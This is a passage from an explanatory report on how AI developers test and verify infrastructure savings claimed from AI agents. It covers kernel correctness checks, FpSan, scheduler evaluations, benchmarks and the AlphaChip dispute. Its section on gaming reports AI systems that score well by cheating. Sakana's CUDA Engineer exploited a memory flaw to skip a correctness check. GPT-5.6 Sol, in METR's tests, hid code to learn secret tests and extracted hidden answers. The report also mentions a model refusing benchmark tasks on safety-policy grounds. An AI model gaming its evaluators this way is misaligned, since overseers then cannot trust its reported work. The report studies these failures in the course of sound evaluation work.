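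In two other pools, the researchers applied the method to every host and used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without it. This let them check whether splitting a pool had distorted the results, for instance because awkward jobs were being left to one half. They also needed whole pools to measure stranded resources accurately.

| Pool | Comparison | Increase in empty hosts |
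|---|---|---|
| Performance-optimised machines, pool 1 | Half the hosts | 2.3 percentage points |
| Performance-optimised machines, pool 2 | Half the hosts | 2.7 points |
| Performance-optimised machines, pool 3 | Half the hosts | 9.2 points |
| Performance-optimised machines, pool 4 | Predicted counterfactual | 4.9 points (95% interval: 0.54 to 9.2) |
| Cost-optimised machines | Predicted counterfactual | 6.1 points (95% interval: 1.9 to 10.0) |

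A percentage point here is 1% of all the hosts in the pool. If the number of empty hosts rose from 200 to 223 in a pool of 1,000, the increase would be 2.3 points, but the number of empty hosts would have grown by 11.5%. The intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In pool 4, the true increase could have been close to zero or almost twice the 4.9-point estimate, which a reader could not tell from the estimate alone.

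Savings can also vary widely within one company. The increase in pool 3 was four times that in pool 1. Across Google's whole fleet, the increase was 4 points for the one type of virtual machine that used the method. The blog post *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) gives only a combined range of 2.3 to 9.2 points for "production pilots and fleet-wide rollouts", so it does not show that the fleet-wide result was in the lower half of that range.

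Empty hosts do not automatically save electricity, because Google may use them for large virtual machines or move them to another pool instead of putting them into a low-power mode. Ling and colleagues write that a one-point increase "can be" equivalent to 1% of a cluster's capacity if Google uses the hosts in certain ways, such as powering them down. Worah and Maas write that it "typically" is.

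This evaluation also helps in judging the 0.7% that Google attributes to AlphaEvolve. In pool 4, the new method reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 5.5%. A single test with that much uncertainty could not have distinguished an effect of 0.7 points from zero. Averaging 13 such tests, if they were independent, would narrow the interval to about 0.7 points either side of the estimate, and Google could use far more data than that. Google could therefore plausibly have measured the 0.7% reliably, but only with a careful comparison.

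The choice of comparison matters more because AlphaEvolve's function and the new method for virtual machines were both in production by May 2024, and both reduce stranded resources. If they affected any of the same machines, a before-and-after comparison could have attributed some of the gains from one to the other.

In Ling and colleagues' simulations of 24 pools, the average increase was 6.1 points, about 50% higher than the 4 points Google measured across the fleet. They nevertheless write that the fleet-wide rollout confirmed their simulations. The simulations covered different pools and a limited period, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the simulator was wrong. But AlphaEvolve's simulated gain, which Google has not published, could differ from the measured 0.7% by a similar proportion.

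## How developers test an agent's changes, and how the tests are gamed

A developer needs good evidence that a change works and will not break anything before it can measure the saving on its fleet. Agents propose far more changes than anyone could try on live machines, so developers start with tests that need little time and hardware, and run the more demanding ones only on the few changes that pass. No developer discussed here has published its complete procedure, so the table combines steps from different companies' accounts with ordinary practice in running large services.

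| Step | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness test | Crashes and wrong results on the tested inputs | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| Numerical check | Mistakes too small or too irregular for a simple comparison | Depends on the check, as with FpSan below |
| Replay of unseen workloads | A change that suits only the workloads used in the search | Traffic that has changed since the recording |
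| Simulation | Poor decisions that affect many machines | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Release to a small share of machines | Crashes and slowdowns on real hardware | Rare faults, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| Fleet measurement | A gain that does not appear in the total | Which of several simultaneous changes caused the gain |
| Rollback | Confirms a suspected cause and stops further damage | Damage already done |

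### Correctness and numerical checks

A correctness test runs the new code on chosen inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted version. A kernel that works through its data in blocks of 128 numbers but mishandles an incomplete last block will pass on inputs of 128, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, and fail on an input of 1,000.

The trusted version can also be wrong. KernelEvolve's language model writes both the PyTorch version and the kernel, so if it gets the operation wrong, both may contain the same mistake and produce matching outputs.

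Some faults vary from run to run. Wafer, a start-up that evaluates kernels written by language models, describes a kernel that overran the chip's fast shared memory and read whatever data was there. A test that allows small differences can miss this fault, so Wafer runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and rejects it if even one bit of the result changes. This can also reject correct kernels, because some add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which can slightly change the result.

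The order of addition matters because computers round after every step. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Fast kernels often reorder sums so that the chip can do several parts at once. A tolerance lets these rewrites pass the test, but it also lets small mistakes through.

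OpenAI used FpSan to help validate GPT‑5.6 Sol's kernels. Triton's official documentation, *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, describes a compiler mode that replaces a kernel's ordinary arithmetic with integer arithmetic to remove rounding from the comparison. For 32-bit numbers, FpSan assigns each possible value its own integer from 0 to $2^{32}-1$. Sums that go past the largest integer start again from 0.

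In this arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the result. On a clock with 16 hours, 9 + 12 gives 5, and adding 7 gives 12. Adding 12 + 7 first gives 3, and 9 + 3 also gives 12. Engineers run the old and new kernels in this mode on the same inputs and compare the results. A correct reordering matches to the last bit, while a kernel that reads the wrong number or leaves out a term will usually give a different result. The results are not the answers to the original calculation, so they are useful only for this comparison.

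cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a blog post by one of the tool's developers, gives a mathematical guarantee. If two kernels $f$ and $g$ are algebraically equivalent, then

$$\mathrm{FpSan}(f)(x) = \mathrm{FpSan}(g)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

This holds for kernels that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and exponentials, and whose sequence of steps does not depend on the input values. Matrix multiplication and most of attention qualify. The proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory. Even if the conjecture is true, the proof shows only that FpSan will not reject a correct rewrite. FpSan could still accept an incorrect one if it matches the original kernel on the inputs that the engineers tried.

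FpSan also cannot detect errors caused by rounding or by numbers too large to store. The expressions $e^{x-y}$ and $e^{x} \times e^{-y}$ are algebraically the same, so FpSan treats them as equal. With $x = 1000$ and $y = 999$, the first gives about 2.7, but the second fails on a real chip because $e^{1000}$ is too large for a 32-bit number. Triton's documentation therefore recommends ordinary numerical tests as well. It also warns that FpSan does not replace a check for synchronisation faults, in which one part of a chip reads a result before another part has finished writing it.

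### From recorded workloads to the fleet

A kernel that gives the right answers may still be fast only on the inputs used to develop it. Testing it on inputs kept out of the search, as Google did with its matrix shapes, can reveal this. Replaying recorded traffic also has limits, because the recording stays the same whatever the change does, while live traffic can shift. For example, an agent that gets its answer sooner also sends its next request sooner.

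A scheduler needs a simulation, such as the one Google built for Borg, because its decisions affect one another across thousands of machines.

The next step is to release the change to a small share of real machines. A serious fault usually shows up quickly, but a rare one may not. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of requests, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

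If a fault affects one request in a million and the test machines handle 100,000 requests an hour, the chance of seeing it is about 10% after one hour and 91% after a day. This assumes that the fault is noticed when it occurs, which is easy for a crash but harder for a slightly worse answer.

A small release can also hide effects that depend on scale. A new scheduler on 1% of the machines may look good because the other 99% take the jobs it handles badly. Measuring the whole fleet corrects for this, but developers must then estimate what would have happened without the change. OpenAI says it verifies that changes "improve the whole system rather than an isolated benchmark". That is the right goal, but OpenAI does not describe the tests or say how it releases and withdraws changes.

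Rollback, which means restoring the old version of the code, can protect against a bad change and also help show whether a change worked. If a gain disappears when engineers restore the old code, the new code probably caused it. But the effects of some changes are hard to undo. If a model has been trained for weeks with a faulty kernel, restoring the old kernel does not repair the model.

### Gains that vanish inside the full model

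*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines why kernels that do well in isolated tests can perform worse than expected in use. In its main example, an agent optimised one layer of an image-recognition model. The new kernel was much faster than the old one when tested alone, but it made the complete model slower.

This happened because each run in the isolated test had to fetch its data from slow memory, whereas in the complete model the previous layer had just produced the data, so it was still in the chip's fast cache. Suppose the old kernel needs 6 microseconds to fetch data from slow memory and 4 to calculate, while the new one needs 2 and 5. The new kernel is faster in the isolated test, taking 7 microseconds instead of 10. If the data is already in the cache and either kernel can fetch it in 1 microsecond, the old kernel is faster, taking 5 microseconds instead of 6.

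Zeng and colleagues describe two other problems. First, a kernel may read past the end of its data. This can crash the program when the kernel runs in the complete model, but an isolated test can miss it because the neighbouring memory often belongs to the same program and the read returns a harmless value. Second, a kernel may help only while the model processes the prompt, so a request with a short prompt and a long answer gains little.

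Their solution is to let an agent search with quick isolated tests but accept a kernel only after running it inside the model:

$$\frac{L(M[c], W)}{L(M, W)} \le 1-\delta$$

$L$ is the time that model $M$ takes on workload $W$, $M[c]$ is the same model with the new kernel $c$, and $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. If $\delta$ is 2%, a workload that took 100 milliseconds must take at most 98 milliseconds with the new kernel.

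With this rule, all ten language models tested became faster. The geometric mean speedup, which is less affected by a few extreme results than an ordinary average, was 3.91 times on an Nvidia A100 and 6.98 times on an H100. The baseline was PyTorch's basic mode, which runs operations one by one and leaves a lot of room for improvement. Llama‑2‑13B, a conventional language model, gained only 1.79 and 1.92 times, and expert-written kernels were still faster in some comparisons.

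The method also covers only a single GPU. A commercial service spreads a model over many GPUs and combines requests from different users, which Zeng and colleagues say would need further acceptance tests. A kernel that passes their test could therefore still save nothing in a data centre.

### How an agent can pass without doing the work

Unlike the accidental problems above, reward hacking occurs when an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for cases where models learn unintended solutions during training because those solutions earn a high reward.

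A search can produce the same result without any training or intention to cheat. If one candidate in a thousand happens to disable the correctness check, it can skip the calculation and get an excellent time, and the search then keeps it and builds on it. Choosing the best of many programs favours those that break the test, just as choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky errors. Measuring the winner again removes most of the luck, but a program that has broken the test will get the same excellent score every time.

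*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists common exploits of KernelBench, the public set of kernel problems that Meta also used. Some models call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, and others write a kernel but never use it. In one case, the generated code does nothing, but the evaluator looks for the output in a region of memory that it has used before, finds a correct answer left there by earlier code, and marks the empty kernel correct. Zeng and colleagues add that models can memorise the expected outputs of a fixed test and write them into the program.

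AlphaEvolve has found similar loopholes in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes verifiers that checked a condition only at separate points, even though it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero but the verifier checks it only at whole numbers, the search can produce a curve that falls below zero between them.

Engineers can fix each of these flaws once they know about it. They can clear the memory before a test, use random inputs, forbid library calls, or check a condition with exact arithmetic. But a search that runs thousands of candidates tests the evaluator far more thoroughly than its designers did, so it may well find the next flaw before they do.

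### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In the best-known public case, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system used language models and an evolutionary search to convert PyTorch code into kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs. Sakana's main claim was that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

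Sakana published the kernels with its report and called the collection "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset". Outsiders ran the kernels and within days found that they could not reproduce some of the speedups. A company update, preserved on the Scrapbox page *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits a reader known as main_horse with discovering the problem.

Sakana's system found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, said the system had "marked its own homework". Sakana publicly acknowledged the flaw and said that combining evolutionary search with language models could "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

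Lange and colleagues later published a paper on more reliable tests for kernels. The comparison table in *LLM4LLM* lists a much smaller speedup from that paper, averaging 1.36 times over PyTorch on KernelBench's second level, or 1.21 times as a geometric mean. The tasks differ from those behind the original claim, so the difference in speedup does not show how much of that claim was false. But the later figures are much closer to what other careful tests have found.

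Sakana examined its results before publishing them, but it trusted a test program that the search had learned to get around. An outsider found the flaw because Sakana had released the code. OpenAI has not released the code for the kernels that GPT‑5.6 Sol rewrote.

### METR's three measurements of GPT‑5.6 Sol

Newer models are better engineers, but they still exploit tests. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT‑5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

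METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this definition, it detected more cheating by GPT‑5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

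The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It concludes that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

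OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and the findings are in any case unflattering to OpenAI.

These results do not show that GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated when it rewrote OpenAI's kernels. METR used different tasks, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But like those tasks, kernel work gives the model a number to improve and a program that checks the result. OpenAI therefore could not assume that a good score meant a good kernel, and it needed tests that would work even if the model tried to game them. It has described only one of its tools, FpSan. FpSan can expose a kernel that skips part of the calculation, but it does not check the timing.

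METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this made the cheating easier to detect. It would be more concerned if a future model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### A benchmark designed to resist gaming

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that was designed to cover complete systems and be difficult to manipulate. It is the closest public equivalent to the work that Google, OpenAI and Meta describe. Sixteen of its 20 tasks involve serving a model, and the other four involve training one. The models have from 1.7 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the tasks use one to 32 chips.

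Each agent starts with a working system based on the official instructions for a widely used serving or training program. It has eight hours to make the system faster and can change almost any part of the software, from the settings to individual kernels. It must not change the model's weights or reduce the work the task requires.

This freedom makes an honest test harder, since an agent that can modify anything might also modify the clock. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the process into three jobs:

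1. The agent works in its own environment and submits all its changes as a single image layer, a package of the files it has added, altered or deleted.
2. A second job applies this layer to a clean copy of the original system and starts it. Nothing else from the agent's environment carries over, so a program left running there has no effect.
3. A third job sends requests to the system, times the responses and checks their quality. It never loads the agent's layer, so the agent's code cannot rewrite the timer or the scoring program.

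In the largest task, the third job spends one hour sending requests to Kimi K3, a model running on 32 GPUs. The requests imitate 20 recorded sessions of a coding agent. They have the same lengths as the originals and repeat earlier passages in the same pattern, but their text is artificial, so the job uses them only to measure speed and tests the quality of the answers separately.

These quality gates depend on the task. Most language models must answer questions about long documents. A speech model must produce recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes with an average error rate of at most 1.4%. In three of the four training tasks, the loss, which measures the model's error, must stay within 2% of the original system's at every update. Some rules prevent specific tricks. For speech, the benchmark counts the length of the reference recording, so slower speech does not raise the score.

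Running the scoring program in a separate job protects it, but does not stop a system from recognising the test requests and treating them differently. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a language model as a judge, which reads the record of what the agent did and the changes it submitted, and looks for shortcuts that would not help with other workloads. This judge can make mistakes, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often it misses an exploit.

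The score for task $i$ is the validated speedup:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_i^{\text{agent}}}{P_i^{\text{base}}} & \text{if the system passes every check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P$ is throughput. A result counts as "faster" only if $s_i$ is above 1.10, so that small fluctuations do not count as improvements. Of 130 results, 86 met this standard, or 66.2%. That is the share of attempts that succeeded, not the size of the gain. The median speedups show that a typical gain was much smaller:

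| Model | Results above 1.10× | Median speedup | Average time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Astra | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.33× | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1.34× | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM‑5.3 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1.28× | 5 h 26 min |
| Qwen3.8‑Max | 14 of 20 (70%) | 1.21× | 6 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.28× | 6 h 29 min |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.13× | 5 h 09 min |
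| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.09× | 5 h 42 min |

Claude Opus 5.5 has only ten results because its other ten tasks ended with an error message that the request might violate the model's safety policy. Wu and colleagues left these tasks out of the averages. Counting them as failures would lower Claude's success rate from 80% to 40%, and if all ten had succeeded, it would have been 90%. The missing tasks include every one that uses more than one machine, so the 80% does not measure Claude's performance on that kind of work and is not directly comparable with GPT‑6 Astra's rate.

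Of the 44 results that did not count as faster, 35 were working systems that gained 10% or less, or slowed down. The other nine scored zero because four did not start properly, four failed the quality gate, and one broke the rules. In one of the quality failures, Qwen3.8‑Max made a training task 25% faster, but the training no longer matched the original closely enough. Seed Evolving broke the rules by changing a setting that controls how a speech model avoids repetition. The speech was still intelligible enough to pass the gate, so the change would have passed if only speed and quality had been tested.

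Wu and colleagues examined every submission and could not identify a new optimisation in seven of the 86 accepted as faster. Without those seven, the success rate would be 61%. They note that a score above the fixed baseline does not prove that the agent improved the system it was given. Each model also attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The starting systems were not highly tuned. Wu and colleagues estimate that these systems reached between 2% and 70% of the throughput theoretically possible on their hardware. A developer that has worked on its serving software for years has probably already made the easiest improvements.

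The benchmark's text-serving tasks also put a light load on the system. They send at most four requests at a time, and some send only one, while a commercial service handles many at once. This favours speculative decoding, which relies on spare capacity. Of 23 submissions that changed speculative decoding, 22 counted as faster. The benchmark is good evidence that agents can speed up complete AI systems, but the same changes might save much less in a busy data centre.

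Four of the ten authors, including the first, work at ByteDance Seed, an AI laboratory owned by TikTok's parent company. The others work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. ByteDance's own model, Seed Evolving, came last, so there is no sign that the authors favoured it. They are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did best, and have no obvious reason to exaggerate those results.

### What a developer's own tests can establish

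A developer can make its evaluator independent of the agent without involving another company. It can run the two on separate machines, keep the test inputs secret, and measure the finished system from outside, as Wu and colleagues do. These steps can give it good grounds for believing that a change is correct on the tested workloads and makes the system faster.

The developer also has strong reasons to want to know whether an agent's changes really work. Users may leave if a kernel gives wrong answers, and the company will run short of GPUs if a claimed saving of 20% does not exist. Large savings at Google or OpenAI are therefore unlikely to be simply the result of an exploited test, because the companies would eventually notice the missing capacity.

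Companies have less incentive to make the published figure accurate. A company can run its service well with a real saving of 12% while announcing 20%, based on a favourable baseline or an especially suitable workload. The company chooses the baseline, the workload and which results to publish, even when the agent is separate from the evaluator.

The separation can also weaken as agents do more of the work. OpenAI says GPT‑5.6 Sol also speeds up the verification of changes. A model that helps write both the code and the tests may overlook the same cases in both. Using a different model as a reviewer or having engineers write the most important tests would reduce this risk. OpenAI does not say whether it does either.

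## What outsiders can confirm

A company that reports a saving of 0.7% is claiming that the new code works, that it is better than the old code, that it runs across the company's machines, and that it saves the stated amount there. Anyone who has the code can check whether it works, but only the company has the measurements needed to check the size of the saving.

The table lists the available kinds of outside evidence, from strongest to weakest.

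| Evidence | What an outsider can confirm | What stays unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A published result that anyone can check | The result is correct | Whether it saves anything in a data centre |
| A new test of a released system | How the system compares with rivals on public examples | How well it works on the company's private data |
| A re-creation with open software | Agents can find improvements of this kind | Whether a particular company's agent achieved its reported saving |
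| A public speed benchmark | How fast a chip and its software run a public model | The speed and cost of the company's own model |
| Prices and accounts | What customers pay and what the company spends | Why its costs changed |
| Energy data | How much electricity a company uses | How much it would have used without the change |

### A matrix method that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's most easily verified result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels reduces the 4×4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, which Novikov and colleagues presented as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years.

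Such methods save multiplications by adding and subtracting entries first, and a reader can check them by multiplying out the brackets. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write out Strassen's method, in which one entry of the answer is the sum of two of the seven products:

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

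The two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel, which leaves exactly what the school method gives.

For AlphaEvolve's method, the same check consists of 4,096 equations. For each, a computer adds 48 products of published coefficients and confirms that the total is the 1 or 0 that the definition of matrix multiplication requires. That is fewer than 200,000 products in all, which a laptop can calculate in moments. The check needs no baseline or counterfactual, and the result doesn't vary from run to run.

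Google published a checking program along with the method. Within weeks, Xu (2025), in *AlphaEvolve Matmul Verification*, shared an independent attempt to verify the method on a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but he was stuck on the last step. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and multiplying two of them takes three or four ordinary multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, later converted it into an equivalent method that uses only fractions and whole numbers. They embedded a program in the paper's PDF so that readers can verify the new method.

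A correct method can still be slow. The version by Dumas and colleagues needs 315 additions and other simple operations alongside its 48 multiplications, while the school method needs only 48 additions alongside its multiplications. The new method is therefore more work on most chips for a single pair of 4×4 matrices. It can be faster when each entry is itself a large block of numbers, because multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them. Even then, it needs only one fewer block multiplication than the 49 in Strassen's method, a reduction of about 2%.

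Others are still improving the algorithm. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cuts the number of other operations to 204. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) reduces the rounding errors, which tend to be larger in fast methods. Google has not reported a data-centre saving from any version. The 23% speedup of its Gemini kernel came from a different result, a rule for choosing tile sizes.

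The novelty of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication method took longer to establish than its correctness, and published accounts still disagree about it. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers, and a catalogue at the University of Lille also names it as the origin of the version listed there. But Moran and colleagues discuss a 48-multiplication method over the complex numbers that Kaporin published in 2024, a year before Google's announcement.

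There is also a proof that no change of coordinates can turn Kaporin's method into one that uses only real numbers. Dumas and colleagues found such a change for AlphaEvolve's method, so the two methods must be different. AlphaEvolve therefore found a new method, but it was probably not the first to need only 48 multiplications.

*Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) gives a formula that requires even fewer multiplications, 46 for 4×4 matrices. It relies on $a \times b$ being equal to $b \times a$, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of blocks, so engineers can't use it on large matrices block by block. Google's claim to have improved on Strassen concerns methods without this restriction.

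AlphaEvolve's scheduling function for Borg is also public, but outsiders can't confirm the reported 0.7% saving from the function alone, because the saving depends on Google's jobs and machines. They could test the function on the records Google has released of eight Borg clusters in May 2019. This would show whether the function reduces stranded resources for those jobs, but not how much it saved across Google's fleet five years later.

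### The dispute over Google's chip-placement system

Outsiders can test a system against alternatives if the company releases enough of it. The longest public dispute of this kind concerns AlphaChip, which Google uses to help lay out its own chips. AlphaChip is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not a language-model agent, but here too a developer reports that its AI has improved the developer's own hardware.

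A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as banks of memory, which designers have to place before the smaller parts. Good placement keeps wires short and signals on time. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time.

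In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported better results than simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Google released part of the code in January 2022. That year, another group inside Google claimed that simulated annealing did better than the system when properly set up.

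Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the released code and reached a similar conclusion. Google's researchers objected that the critics' earlier paper had not been peer reviewed and that the tests were unfair to AlphaChip. The critics have since revised their study to answer the technical objections:

| Google's objection | What the critics changed |
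|---|---|
| They had not pre-trained the network on other chip designs, which Google considers essential | They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, and also pre-trained their own |
| Training may have stopped too early | They doubled the number of training rounds from 200 to 400 |
| They used older 45 and 12 nanometre manufacturing technologies | They added 7 nanometre designs, including Google's own public example |
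| They used too little computing power | They raised the number of data-collection jobs from 26 to 256 |

Google's team had used 512 data-collection jobs, but the critics cite guidance from Google's own researchers that more jobs make training faster, not better.

The revised study covers three designs in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of signal timing in six. A commercial tool from Cadence had the shortest wiring of all in eight. The results for a processor design called BlackParrot, in the 45 nanometre technology, show how large the differences can be:

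| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire length | Power | Total signal delay beyond the target | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 322 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

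The proxy cost is the score that AlphaChip learns to reduce:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wire length} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

Each term is a quick estimate on its own scale. The human layout has the worst proxy cost in the table but the least signal delay, and it uses less power than AlphaChip's. A system can therefore score well on its own evaluator and still produce a worse chip. Shen and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests of infrastructure software.

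Google still has a reasonable defence. A network that learns from earlier designs should improve with better examples, and Google has years of private TPU designs that the critics have never seen. On Ariane, a smaller processor, Google's pre-trained network scored better than the one the critics pre-trained, so the choice of training examples may matter. The critics also have an interest in the outcome, because Cheng and Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the rival methods in the study.

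Neither side has shown how AlphaChip compares with the best alternatives on real TPUs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data behind the 2021 paper. The public evidence is against a general claim that AlphaChip beats older methods, but it doesn't rule out an advantage on Google's own chips. The dispute has lasted more than four years, even though Google has released far more of AlphaChip than OpenAI has of its kernels.

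### Re-creations with open software

Researchers without access to a company's system can build a similar one and see whether it finds improvements. OpenEvolve is an open-source program that follows the published description of AlphaEvolve. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve on several problems in running computer systems. Most searches took a few hours and cost between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars.

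One problem concerned models made of many sub-networks, called experts, where each token uses only a few. Some experts get more work than others, so the serving software regularly rearranges them among the GPUs. OpenEvolve found a rearranging algorithm that ran five times as fast as the best one known. If rearranging took 1% of the total time, the new algorithm would save 0.8% of the total.

In another problem, the program had to decide when to rent spare cloud machines, which are cheap but which the provider can take back at short notice. OpenEvolve's policy saved about 30% more than one designed by experts. If the experts' policy cut a $1,000 bill by $100, OpenEvolve's would cut it by about $130.

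In most cases Cheng, Liu and colleagues ran the solutions in simulators, partly because real systems were too slow to test and too large for the model to read. They acknowledge that it is hard to build a simulator that is both cheap and accurate. They also call their results a lower bound on what such programs can do, since their students did little tuning. That may be true of the search, but the savings in real use could still be smaller than those in simulation.

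Their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), also relies mainly on simulators. It notes that OpenEvolve has no built-in check for correctness, so users have to write evaluators that reject faulty programs.

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares another open system with AlphaEvolve's published scores. That system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. On two of the circle problems it did so with a small, freely available language model, at about a tenth of the cost of a leading commercial one. AlphaEvolve was clearly better on some of the others. The comparison supports Google's description of its method, but it doesn't test the 0.7% figure because none of the nine problems involves a data centre.

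The closest academic counterpart to OpenAI's work on load balancing is the system in *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which keeps rewriting its own rules while it serves a model. One part of the system handles requests, while another uses a language model to write new rules and tests them on a recording of recent traffic. If the new rules do better than the current ones, the system switches to them.

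Jiang and colleagues first measured how much the rules matter. Total time was 33% longer than the best possible with rules that called for very careful planning and moved a lot of work between machines, and 40% longer with rules that did as little as possible. Rules tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of their throughput during sudden bursts. The self-rewriting system performed 34% better on average than leading serving systems, and up to 53% better.

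These experiments make the companies' claims more believable, since it would be surprising if OpenAI, with a better model and more data, found nothing to improve. But the experiments are weak evidence of how much the companies saved, because an experienced operator may already have rules that change with traffic. RSIBench-Infra has the same limitation, since its agents start with systems that are not highly tuned.

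### Public speed benchmarks

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how efficiently different chips serve openly available language models. In August 2026, Friar reported that Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, had achieved higher peak throughput per kilowatt and a shorter wait for each token on the benchmark than the commercial systems in the comparison. That test used GPT‑OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The chip also did well with two other companies' models.

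A shared test prevents some of the tricks that a private one allows, because every chip runs the same model and readers can see which systems are compared. But an outsider would need one of OpenAI's chips to repeat the company's result.

The benchmark is also weak evidence for the savings OpenAI attributes to GPT‑5.6 Sol. That model is not public, it uses a different draft model and kernels, and no standard test reproduces OpenAI's mix of traffic. Because demand varies over the day, a peak figure is higher than the daily average. A fast result on InferenceX could make it more plausible that OpenAI is good at serving models, but not that an agent cut its costs by 20%.

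Outsiders can directly measure how many tokens a model uses per task, because developers charge by the token. Friar cites an index of coding tasks by the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which GPT‑5.6 Sol used 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. Using fewer tokens lowers the cost of a finished task even if each token costs as much to produce as before, so this saving is different from the 20% and 15% that OpenAI reported in July.

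### What prices and accounts show

OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026 would have been possible with or without lower costs. Suppose that serving a million tokens costs a developer $5 and that it charges customers $10:

| | Cost | Price | Profit as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $5 | $10 | 50% |
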